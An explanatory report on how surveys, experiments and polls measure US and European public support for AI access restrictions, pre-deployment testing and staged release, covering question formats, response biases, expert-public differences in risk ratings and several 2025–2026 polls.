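# How public preferences on AI governance measures are measured across threat scenarios

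## The three measures and the ways of asking about them

Researchers use surveys, experiments and organised discussions to find out what rules citizens want for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and have largely decided for themselves when to release them and who could use them. Governments now want a say in those decisions, which makes it more useful to know what the public would accept.

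The answers depend on what respondents have in mind. Someone who pictures a system that helps design a virus may want safety tests much more than someone who pictures a chatbot that writes school essays. Researchers therefore vary the threat scenario, a description of a harm AI might cause, such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of human control. They also vary the capability level, or how much the AI in the question can do, from today's systems up to superhuman AI.

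### What the measures are

An access restriction is a rule or company decision that limits who may use an AI model or which of its capabilities they may use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the risks of very advanced AI, describes a developer keeping two versions of a model, one with a sensitive capability (say, skill at breaking into computer systems) and one without it. People who pass a review reach the full version through a separate, secured connection, and everyone else gets the reduced one. The developer chooses this restriction, which may be permanent, but governments can also impose restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

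Restrictions on access to a model can fail. Meta limited the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that make up the trained model) to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case, but a week later the weights leaked and anyone could download them (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). A survey respondent who favours restricted access probably assumes the restriction will hold.

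Pre-deployment testing is the safety evaluation of a model before release, by the developer, an independent body or a government. President Donald Trump set up one form of it in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, a developer may give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to be covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not create a licence or permit requirement. During the test, the developer withholds the whole model from outside users, but it still decides whether to release the model. The Congressional Research Service says that developers may decline to take part, the criteria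 may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, similarly receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

A test is also less conclusive than the word may suggest to a layperson. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts guided, states that results on standard tests cannot by themselves reliably predict how risky a model will be in real use.

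Staged release means releasing a model to successively larger groups of users, with a check between the steps. In the best-known early case, OpenAI staged the size of the model instead of the size of the audience. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email and abusive posts on social media. A version with 355 million parameters (a measure of a model's size) followed in May. Versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion came later, after OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse. The process took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which explains that developers are supposed to use the time between stages to watch for malicious use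 and study possible harms. If the checks go well, everyone eventually gets the full model, so the developer withholds only early access.

OpenAI made the GPT-2 decisions itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) instead proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets a model early, partly so that outside auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further by having regulators, not developers, administer the tiers of access.

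Real policies combine the measures. Order 14409, for example, provides for a government test, then early access for selected partners, then a wider release. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), points out that the order contains no public definition of the models it covers and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A pollster who asks about "safety testing" has to leave out nearly all of this, so respondents supply the missing details from their own assumptions.

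### Why ask the public

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the main political reasons for studying public preferences. Rules that match what citizens want are more likely to win their compliance and keep their trust, and as AI enters mass politics, public opinion affects which options elected officials can credibly pursue. Public preferences also matter for legitimacy, meaning whether people accept an institution's right to make the rule. Seger and colleagues add that if the public prefers to keep certain systems in few hands, democratic control of AI may require restricting access, which companies promising to "democratise" AI tend to miss.

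One objection is that the subject is too technical for mass opinion. Few citizens could tell whether 30 days is long enough to test a model for cyber capabilities. Even a well-informed American would struggle, because the government's tests are classified. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that a few short questions can rarely capture views on such nuanced issues.

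The objection is strong against asking the public to set a testing period or a technical threshold. It is much weaker against asking how much delay people would accept for more safety, or whether they want a company or a government to make the final decision, because these are largely questions of value and trust. Research on climate policy offers some support for this. Dreksler and colleagues cite an analysis of 89 datasets in which knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to opinions on climate policies, while the perceived fairness and effectiveness of the policies mattered most. People evidently form policy views without mastering the science, but they can be wrong about whether a policy will be effective, which is partly a technical matter.

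### Six ways of asking

The simplest method is the support-or-oppose item, in which the researcher describes one measure and records approval. An invented example on pre-deployment testing:

> Would you support or oppose a law under which an independent body must test the most capable AI models for dangers before a company may release them? (Strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose, not sure)

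Respondents judge the law alone, without being told of any drawbacks, such as what a test might delay. This makes the law easy to support. High support shows that people find the idea acceptable, but it is weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

A forced choice makes respondents pick between competing options. The same subject might become:

> Which is closer to your view? (A) Independent experts should test the most capable AI models before release, even if useful products arrive several months later. (B) Companies should release models when they consider them ready, and the government should step in if harm occurs.

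Now the respondent has to weigh safety against delay. Support for testing will often be lower than in the first question, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is being inconsistent. The result depends heavily on the alternative, so a researcher can make testing look popular or unpopular by pairing it with a weak or an attractive one. A forced choice also hides people in the middle. In a British government survey that Dreksler and colleagues describe, 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and the largest group, 43%, considered the two equal. With only two options, that 43% would have had to take a side or skip the question.

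A question can also offer more than two options. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults to choose who should manage the most powerful AI from six options: the US government, another country's government, a company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight at all. The respondents had earlier rated US dominance in AI as very important, but they preferred the two partnerships. From the ratings alone, a researcher might well have predicted that they would choose the US government.

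In a ranking, respondents put several measures in order:

> Put these steps in order, from the one the government should take first to the one it should take last: (a) have independent experts test the most capable AI models before release; (b) limit who may use their most dangerous capabilities; (c) make companies release them to small groups before the general public; (d) make companies pay for the damage their models cause.

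Ranking the four steps shows which ones people prioritize, but not whether they approve of them. Respondents have to put one step first even if they dislike all four, and one last even if they strongly support all four. The public may want testing very much even if it ranks third.

The remaining methods give respondents more to read. In a scenario with randomly varied details, a computer randomly assigns each person one version of a short story. One group might read that a company's new model can find weaknesses in hospital computers, while another reads that it can explain how to make a dangerous virus. Both groups then say whether the company should release the model. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the researcher can attribute the difference to the detail that changed.

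In a conjoint experiment, people choose between whole proposals that vary in several details at once. Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents pairs drawn from eight hypothetical regulations, which differed in their aim (innovation or safety), who would be in charge (public authorities or private firms) and level (national or international). Respondents picked one regulation from each pair and also rated each separately. From the choices, the researchers could calculate how often people picked proposals with a given feature, which is called the marginal mean. Because respondents have to choose, they cannot simply endorse everything. However, each feature has to fit into a few words, and Lundgren and Tallberg used only three features to keep the comparison manageable.

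Finally, a researcher can brief people before asking, for example with a paragraph on benefits and risks or a weekend of discussion with experts. The aim is to obtain an informed preference, one that people state after reading balanced information or discussing the question. The result estimates what the public would think if it knew more, but it does not predict how voters who never saw the briefing will react. Dreksler and colleagues caution that others often cite such results without mentioning that respondents had read arguments beforehand.

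### Common errors in survey answers

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with or support whatever a question proposes. Suppose 70% of a sample agree that "companies should have to test AI models before release", and later in the same survey 45% agree that "companies should be free to release AI models without testing them". At least 15% must have agreed with both statements. Support-or-oppose items are the most prone to this bias. A forced choice avoids it because there is no single proposal to agree with.

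Non-attitudes are answers that people give on the spot without having had a prior opinion. The polling firm Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its polls. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2022, 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about this person and another 6% "a fair amount". These respondents may have wanted to look well informed. If 12% of a sample will claim to know a politician who does not exist, some respondents will surely offer a view on a testing regime they first heard of in the survey question.

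A "not sure" option lets such people avoid guessing, and it can change the reported result. Suppose 62% of respondents support a testing law and 38% oppose it when those are the only answers offered. If "not sure" is added, the same people might split into 45% in support, 25% opposed and 30% unsure. One newspaper could report a clear majority in support and another could report that most people do not back the law, although the balance among those with an opinion has hardly changed (45 out of 70 is 64%). In a database of AI survey questions that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, only 11% had an "I don't know" option, so much of the published support for AI rules may include guesses.

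Survey results also depend on who answers. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when the pollster draws home addresses by lot. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who answer online surveys. Pollsters can adjust a panel to match the population in age, gender and education, but volunteers may still differ in ways these adjustments miss, such as using AI tools far more than their neighbours do. Some also answer carelessly. In research that Dreksler and colleagues cite, the Pew Research Center found that 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers that leaned systematically positive, which would inflate support for almost any proposal. Random samples are expensive, and only 18% of the 112 AI opinion studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify used one.

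The margin of error expresses how much a perfect random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. At the usual 95% confidence level it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For a result of 50% among 1,000 people, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. If pollsters drew many such samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure. For a subgroup of 250 people, such as those over 65, the margin doubles to about 6 points. The formula covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, so a loaded question put to 100,000 people would still give a misleading result despite its tiny margin of error.

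### The same person or different groups

To find out whether preferences change with the threat, researchers can ask each person about several scenarios (a within-person design) or randomly assign people to groups and give each group a different scenario (a between-group design).

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 60% want mandatory testing when the danger is a cyberattack and 70% want it when the danger is a biological weapon. If everyone answered both questions, the researcher can see who switched. If 12% moved towards testing and 2% moved away, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 2 points. If 500 people answered one question and 500 the other, the margin is about 6 points. The researcher also cannot tell a small shift in one direction from large shifts that mostly cancel out, because nobody answered both questions.

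The within-person design is therefore more precise, but earlier questions can influence later answers. Dreksler and colleagues describe a pressure towards consistency, in which respondents stick to the position they took at the start of a survey even if they have changed their minds. That would make scenarios look more alike than they are. Earlier questions can also exaggerate differences, because a person who sees a cyberattack, then a biological weapon, then human extinction may notice the escalation and feel that their answers should escalate too. Lundgren and Tallberg presented AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare in random order, which helps by spreading such effects evenly over the scenarios but does not remove them.

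People in a between-group study see only one scenario, so they cannot compare it with others or notice an escalation. Their answers are closer to a reaction to a single news story. But one group may call a serious cyberattack "very dangerous", another may say the same of a catastrophe, and both may ask for the same rules, although they would have distinguished sharply between the two if they had seen them side by side. A researcher with a large sample can get some of the advantages of both designs by giving everyone several scenarios in random order and checking whether the pattern also appears in the first answers alone, which no earlier scenario could have influenced.

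## What lay respondents understand about AI risks

Whichever design a researcher picks, answers mean little unless respondents understand the danger in the question. There are several kinds of understanding, and a respondent may have one without another. Someone may have heard of AI-enabled cyberattacks without being able to explain how AI would help the attacker. Someone else may explain it well but badly misjudge how likely a major attack is. A person who has never heard the word "hallucination" (a false statement that an AI system presents as fact) may still check everything a chatbot tells her because it once cited a court case that did not exist.

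Familiarity with terms is probably the easiest of these to measure and the least useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center report in which only a small percentage of Americans could identify AI in everyday situations. People who overlook the AI in products they already use will presumably picture something else, perhaps a robot, when a pollster asks about "AI", which is a good reason to describe the system in the question. But someone who fails such a quiz may still judge a harm accurately after reading about it in ordinary language.

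### A survey built from real incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, used ordinary language throughout their study of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. They took 12 failure modes from an existing list. Failure modes are recurring ways in which an AI system, its developers or its users cause harm. They wrote two short scenarios for each, many of them fictionalised from public databases of AI incidents. The scenarios feature an invented chatbot called Waso, so that opinions about ChatGPT or another real product would not influence the answers.

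In one scenario, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes, and it suggests one that includes a cereal with nuts. In another, a bored user asks for fun places nearby and receives an address and a real person's name, email address and phone number. In a third, a lawyer copies Waso's legal research into court filings without checking it, and in a fourth, a newspaper writer uses Waso to invent a fatal train accident.

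Eight specialists in responsible AI then checked whether each scenario illustrated the failure it was supposed to. Each specialist saw 12 of the 24 scenarios, so four people judged each one. They first picked the failure modes they thought explained the outcome, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed with it. At least three of the four agreed on 21 scenarios. The researchers moved two of the remaining scenarios to a different failure mode and settled the last by discussion.

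In one of the two reclassified scenarios, a student researching a current event receives long excerpts from a paywalled news article. The researchers had written this as a case of a chatbot giving a poor answer, but at least three of the four specialists attributed it to how the developers collect and use data. Even people who study these failures can disagree about whether a case involves a faulty output or a developer's decision.

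This check was fairly limited. Seven of the eight specialists were graduate students, and asking people to agree with an explanation they have just read invites acquiescence bias. The check also covered only the labels, and nobody tested whether the 24 scenarios represent the risks of generative AI as a whole. Most of the scenarios are about everyday use, and none involves a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

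The survey ran in August 2025 with 960 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw one scenario. Half read only the opening situation, such as the request for nut-free recipes, and wrote what could go wrong, what might follow from it and how likely each was. The other half also read what went wrong, rated how likely something similar was in the real world and described a possible consequence. Everyone then wrote who should address the potential harms of generative AI.

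The researchers sorted these written answers into categories so they could report them as percentages. Two people independently coded part of the answers to each question, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance). One person coded the rest alone only if kappa was above 0.7 for every category and averaged at least 0.8. Otherwise, both people coded all the answers.

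Open questions have a clear advantage here, because respondents cannot tick a risk they have never thought about. However, respondents may not mention every risk they know about. A participant who writes only about AI giving wrong answers may also know a great deal about data collection.

### What participants noticed and missed

Asked what could go wrong, 27.8% of respondents described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described hallucination, both of which a user can notice on the screen. Far fewer mentioned how developers collect data, whether they explain a model's limitations, or whether they fail to anticipate some uses. Few mentioned malicious use, although it is common in reported incidents. Earlier, when participants explained their opinion of generative AI's capabilities, 54.8% wrote only positive things, including one who considered AI "non biased and fact based".

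Li and colleagues conclude that people mostly know the failures they have experienced. A chatbot user regularly sees wrong answers but never sees a company assembling its training data or deciding that a model is ready for release. The 63 participants who did not use generative AI brought up data collection more often than users did, which fits this explanation. One objected that the technology rests on "the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". People apparently have to learn about developers' conduct from sources other than using the technology, and that knowledge may be part of why some refuse to use it at all.

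Comparing the two versions of each scenario also suggests that people who would not have thought of a privacy failure can often see the harm once the failure is described to them. Among the roughly 20 people who read only that a user was looking for places to visit, eight worried about wasted time and four about physical injury. Among the roughly 20 who also read that Waso had given out a stranger's contact details, ten named the disclosure of personal information as a consequence. These groups are tiny, so the numbers are rough.

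For the paywalled article, the researchers had expected participants to mention the loss of copyright, but the only consequence that came up often was financial loss. Eight people named it, and some of them may have been thinking of the publisher's loss.

Participants showed some awareness of what developers do. When they explained their opinion of generative AI's impact, 11.6% mentioned the environment, and the energy and water that AI uses depend heavily on how companies build and run it. When asked who should act, some called on companies to add safeguards or collect data differently. But they seldom thought of these matters when picturing one person's conversation with a chatbot. Most scenarios cast the reader as the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged people from imagining users who do harm.

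The categories could also have contributed. "Poor output" included remarks as general as "AI can make mistakes", which show little understanding of how AI fails. The researchers put copying of source material in a separate category, so the data collection category may not include some concerns about developers' use of other people's work.

The sample was also unusual in that 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew study that the researchers cite. This is probably because the invitation mentioned generative AI and Prolific users know more about technology than most people. The general public may well be less aware of hallucination than the participants were, but could be more aware of data collection, which non-users brought up more often.

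Judgements of probability followed a different pattern from awareness. Most participants thought the failure they had imagined or read about was likely to happen. Everyone who read about students generating their essays with Waso called it very likely, while only one person said the same of a chatbot replying with gibberish. Participants tended to consider physical harm less likely than other kinds. In an earlier survey cited by Li and colleagues, which described risks more abstractly, respondents considered most of them unlikely. The researchers suspect that the concrete stories explain the difference. If they are right, a pollster who adds detail to make a threat scenario easier to understand will also make the threat seem more probable, and may attribute the effect of the detail to the threat itself.

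### Consequences for questions about testing and release

Li and colleagues did not ask about testing or release, so the connection to those policies is an inference. The connection is clearest for pre-deployment testing, where a respondent who associates AI failure with wrong answers may take "safety testing" to mean checking that a model's answers are right. A model could pass every such check and still have the advanced cyber capabilities that the US government tests for. The respondent might therefore be satisfied with a test that misses the danger the policy is meant to address.

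Access restrictions make most sense to people who have misuse in mind, but few participants mentioned misuse unprompted. People who picture only honest users may see a restriction as an unfair limit on a useful tool. The case for staged release depends partly on developers discovering uses they did not foresee, and participants rarely mentioned unforeseen uses either. The amount of explanation in a survey question is therefore likely to affect support for these two measures more than support for testing.

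Researchers could check this by randomly giving half the respondents an extra sentence on how the harm would arise. A cheaper option is an open follow-up, as in this invented example:

> You said you support testing the most capable AI models before release. What should the tests look for?

If most respondents said the tests check whether a model gives correct information, a headline about public support for tests of dangerous capabilities would be misleading, even if the percentage was accurate. They might answer very differently after reading about a model that can break into hospital computers, but scenarios about recipes and trivia nights can't show whether they would.

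### How experts and the public judge the same risks

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 118 AI experts and 396 registered US voters in October 2023. They asked about 18 risks from "advanced AI", which they described as much more capable than current technology. The risks ranged from monopolies and loss of privacy to human extinction. Respondents used sliders to rate each risk's likelihood within "the next decade or two", from 0 to 100%, and its impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

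Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, with the larger difference in impact. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical risks but would do far more damage. Misuse was among the biggest disagreements, with voters rating both its likelihood and its impact much higher than experts did. In this survey, misuse meant terrorist attacks with biological, chemical or autonomous weapons and major cyberattacks.

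This is compatible with the rarity of malicious use in the answers that Li and colleagues collected, because the tasks were different. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the attacker and the weapon, and voters only had to place a slider. They could do that without knowing which steps in making a biological weapon AI would help with. The amount of explanation also varied between risks. The item on civilisational collapse outlined how people might lose control of the food supply and starve, while the one on extinction asked only how likely AI was to lead to it. Differences between the ratings of two risks could therefore partly reflect how well the researchers explained them.

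Neither sample was very strong. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published papers at leading machine learning conferences, and 120 of them, or 1.5%, agreed to take part. Those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI. The voters came from an online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers heavily to match the electorate. They estimate that the weighting reduced the sample's precision by a factor of 2.8, so the 396 voters were equivalent to a perfect random sample of about 141. The margin of error for a result of 50% is therefore about 8 percentage points.

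Brauner and colleagues asked about more topics in less detail. They wrote 71 statements about AI in ten years' time, some as short as "AI is humorous", and gave each respondent a random 15. After excluding careless answers, they had 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, mostly in Germany. Respondents rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and whether it would be good or bad. The researchers converted the answers to a scale on which −100 means that everyone chose the "will not happen" or "low risk" end and 100 means that everyone chose the opposite end, so the scores are not probabilities.

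On average, the academics rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). The averages conceal much larger differences on single statements, including these:

| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is humorous | 44 | −18 | −60 | −23 |
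| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| explains its decisions | 30 | 0 | −51 | 11 |
| helps us to have better relationships | 0 | −46 | −31 | 33 |

The public and the academics differed most, by 62 points, on how likely AI is to be funny, which matters little for governance. The next two gaps matter more. The public rated the destruction of humanity as much more likely than the academics did (56 points), while the academics were much more confident that AI would favour certain groups of people (54 points). A single user can't easily detect such favouritism, because it shows up only when someone compares how a system treats many people. This fits the finding of Li and colleagues that people notice the failures they encounter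 themselves.

The table also shows that experts are not calmer than the public about every risk, since they rated misuse by criminals as more likely than the public did. In the American survey, experts rated misuse as less likely than voters did. Differences in the wording of the questions probably explain much of this contrast. Some criminal is almost certain to misuse AI within ten years, so a well-informed person should rate that as very likely. A deadly terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon requires several uncertain steps, and specialists may be more aware of how each could fail. Whether experts seem more or less worried than the public about misuse therefore depends as much on the question as on the experts' views.

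Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Each academic rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 academics rated each one, and an average from so few people can easily be off by 25 points. The academics were also younger than the public sample (a median age of 36.5 against 51) and mostly male, so some of the gaps may come from age and gender. Just over half of the academics described their knowledge as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert.

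Some of the public's ratings are hard to take as considered judgements. When asked how good or bad each development would be if it came true, the public gave the destruction of humanity −43 and misuse by criminals −66. Few people can believe that misuse by criminals would be worse. Most respondents never saw both statements, and some may have given a development a moderate rating because they did not expect it to happen. Brauner and colleagues interpret the academics' wider range of ratings as evidence of more differentiated views. But guesswork and inattention would also pull the public's averages towards the middle, so that unlikely developments seem likelier and terrible ones less bad. That could account for part of the gap on the destruction of humanity.

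The experts' ratings also can't be treated as correct answers. People who write machine learning papers have no special knowledge of terrorist groups or labour markets. Brauner and colleagues mention research suggesting that experts are usually only slightly better than laypeople at forecasting complex developments. A gap between the two groups' ratings shows that their expectations differ, but only sometimes that the public is mistaken.

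### Whether a sound preference requires technical knowledge

The American survey offers a small test of how far policy preferences depend on risk estimates. Although voters and experts disagreed about how likely the risks were, more than half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage most of them. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose the companies, and the remaining option was national governments. The groups differed sharply on the pace of AI development, with voters more inclined to slow it down. This makes sense if people choose who should be in charge mainly based on trust, while their preferred pace depends more on how much danger they expect. The evidence is limited because the international option combined very different bodies, and respondents could not choose testing or restricted access as a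 response to the risks.

Much of the disagreement between the public and experts may also be about values. In the German survey, Brauner and colleagues calculated how strongly perceived risks and benefits predicted a person's overall verdict on AI. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for academics, and about twice as much for the public. More information might change how risky people think AI is, but it would not show them how much weight to give to risk. The calculation could exaggerate the influence of risk, because people who generally dislike AI may mark it down on every scale.

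More knowledge would not necessarily reassure people either. Brauner et al. and Li et al. both cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, although other research has linked familiarity with AI to greater trust. Educating the public about AI therefore might not reduce demand for regulation.

Participants in the 24-scenario survey suggest that people can miss the details and still have a reasonable view of oversight. Few of them thought of developers' data practices, yet 46.7% said that AI companies should address the harms of generative AI, and 48.9% named regulators or governments. Some reasoned that the companies should deal with the harms because they had built the systems, and that governments were needed to make sure they did. People can follow that argument without knowing how a language model works.

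Respondents' ignorance is a bigger problem when their preference depends on a false belief about what users can see. One participant wrote, "It's really the user's responsibility to understand what limitations generative AI has." A user can check a recipe for nuts, but can't check how a company collected its data or what dangerous capabilities it found before release. One person might oppose pre-deployment testing because they think users can spot the problems themselves, and another because they distrust the government. A support-or-oppose item records the same answer for both, although only the first would have good reason to reconsider after learning what users can't check.

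## Support for pre-deployment testing: three US surveys in different formats

Between November 2025 and June 2026, three large American surveys included questions about testing powerful AI models or having outsiders oversee the companies that build them. The share in favour ranged from 29% to 89%. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in seven months, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions and the answer options.

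### Eight questions from the AI Policy Institute

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026 and published every question and result in *AI Toplines* (2026). In its accompanying report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI treats eight of the questions as measures of support for federal oversight. Respondents could support or oppose a single proposal in three of these questions and had to choose between two approaches in the other five.

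| Subject of the question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill making companies test models before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
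| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Testing by government experts | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The lowest figure comes from a question about existing practice. AIPI told respondents that the government was working with companies so government experts could test advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. It said supporters expected the testing to catch serious risks, while critics feared too much government influence and slower American AI development. It then asked, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?"

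Support was 12 points higher for a bill in Congress that would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release than for testing by government experts. The arguments for and against were similar, but the bill would make testing compulsory and have the companies do it. Among Democrats, 56% supported testing by government experts and 72% supported the bill, compared with 65% and 72% of Republicans. Who does the testing may matter to Democrats in particular, because 86% of them strongly disapproved of President Trump's performance in the same survey, and some may not have wanted his administration to examine the models.

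Question order could also have contributed. The item on government experts was the first in the questionnaire to mention AI. The item on the bill came near the end, after three agree-or-disagree statements about keeping AI under control, including one that there is "a serious risk of losing control". If everyone answered in the published order, those statements may have made testing seem more urgent.

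The question closest to current policy asked voters whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, or should be free to decide whether to let the government test their models. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued the same month, made government testing voluntary. AIPI gave no arguments for either side and did not mention the possible costs or delays of required review. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% chose required review.

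AIPI's highest figure, 78%, is the hardest to interpret. According to the report, the central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the question behind this figure has no counterargument. The no-regulation option makes users responsible for any illegal activity and offers no benefit, such as faster innovation. The other option describes guardrails that would stop AI from escaping human control or being used to make bioweapons, and it states no drawback. It also doesn't mention testing. The questions on drug-style review, on AI opportunity and on who should set standards each include an argument for both sides, and support in those ranges from 62% to 69%.

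The eight results do not independently confirm one another. AIPI says it used split samples for several topics, showing different versions to different people, but the published results show a reduced number of respondents only for two questions, on voting and party leaning. If all 1,007 people answered all eight questions, many within a few minutes of one another, pressure to be consistent would have made the results more alike. In every forced choice about regulation or review, the winning option is also listed second in the published questionnaire. A pollster can cancel out any tendency to pick the first or last option by reversing the order for half the sample.

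### Standards, a ban or no regulation

AIPI also compared guardrails and no regulation with a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban would last until research had shown that such systems would be safe. AIPI offered the three policies in pairs:

- Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Guardrails beat the ban by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

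The ban had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was guardrails. At least 42% of respondents must have chosen it in the first case but not the second. AIPI concludes that these voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition, which seems right. Quoting only the 63% would mislead readers about how many Americans want to stop AI development.

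The institute had asked an earlier version of this question in January 2025, when it surveyed 1,228 people for the news site Transformer. Transformer reported the results in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, and the full wording is in *AIPI Toplines* (2025). In that survey, 73% preferred "safety mandates" and 7% preferred no regulation. The later figure of 78% doesn't show that support for regulation rose, because the policy had changed. Under the 2025 version, companies could release a model only after a government board had certified that they had dealt with extreme risks. AIPI dropped the board from the 2026 version. The older question is therefore the better measure of support for pre-deployment testing, and it suggests that most people accept even a government veto over release when the only alternative is no regulation.

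The wording of the choice between a ban and no regulation barely changed, with only small edits such as replacing "larger" systems with "more powerful" ones. Support for the ban rose from 48% to 63%, support for no regulation stayed at 17 or 18%, and "not sure" fell from 34% to 19%. Among people with an opinion, the ban's share rose only from 73% to 79%, about as much as chance could produce in samples of this size. So the clearest change is that fewer people were undecided. Some may have made up their minds as AI became more prominent in the news, but AIPI also switched to surveying likely voters, who presumably follow politics more closely and are less often unsure.

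### Why Verasight found 89%

A week after AIPI's poll, on 18 and 19 June 2026, the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Another page, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), gives this last figure as 80%, presumably because of rounding. It also reports that 53% strongly supported independent review and 45% strongly supported the power to block a release.

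The closest AIPI item is the bill on mandatory testing, which 71% supported. The 18-point gap is much larger than the 5 points or so that sampling error could explain. It could come from differences in the answer options, the wording or the population surveyed.

The answer options alone could explain most of the gap between Verasight's and AIPI's results. Verasight's results for these items list four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no "not sure". AIPI offered "not sure", and 16% chose it. Excluding those people raises support for the bill in AIPI's survey from 71% to 85% (71 out of 84), 4 points below Verasight's figure. This assumes that undecided people would have split like everyone else if they had been made to choose, but some might have skipped the question and others might have agreed out of politeness.

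Other questions in Verasight's survey suggest that many of its respondents would have chosen "not sure" if offered it. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. More than half gave a similarly noncommittal answer when asked whom to trust on one particular model. At least three in ten respondents therefore supported giving the government power to block a release but did not say that it should have the final say. The two questions differ, because the one on blocking assumes that somebody has already found a risk. But among people with an opinion on disputes, 77% sided with the government, close to the 81% who supported the power to block.

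Results among Republican voters provide another rough check. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked 750 of them to choose between testing required by law, voluntary testing and no testing standards, without a "not sure" option, and 71% chose testing required by law (ARI, 2026). In AIPI's survey, 62% of Republicans chose required review, or 72% if the undecided are excluded. The 71% and 72% figures are close partly by chance, because the two surveys described the tests differently and ARI's offered a third option.

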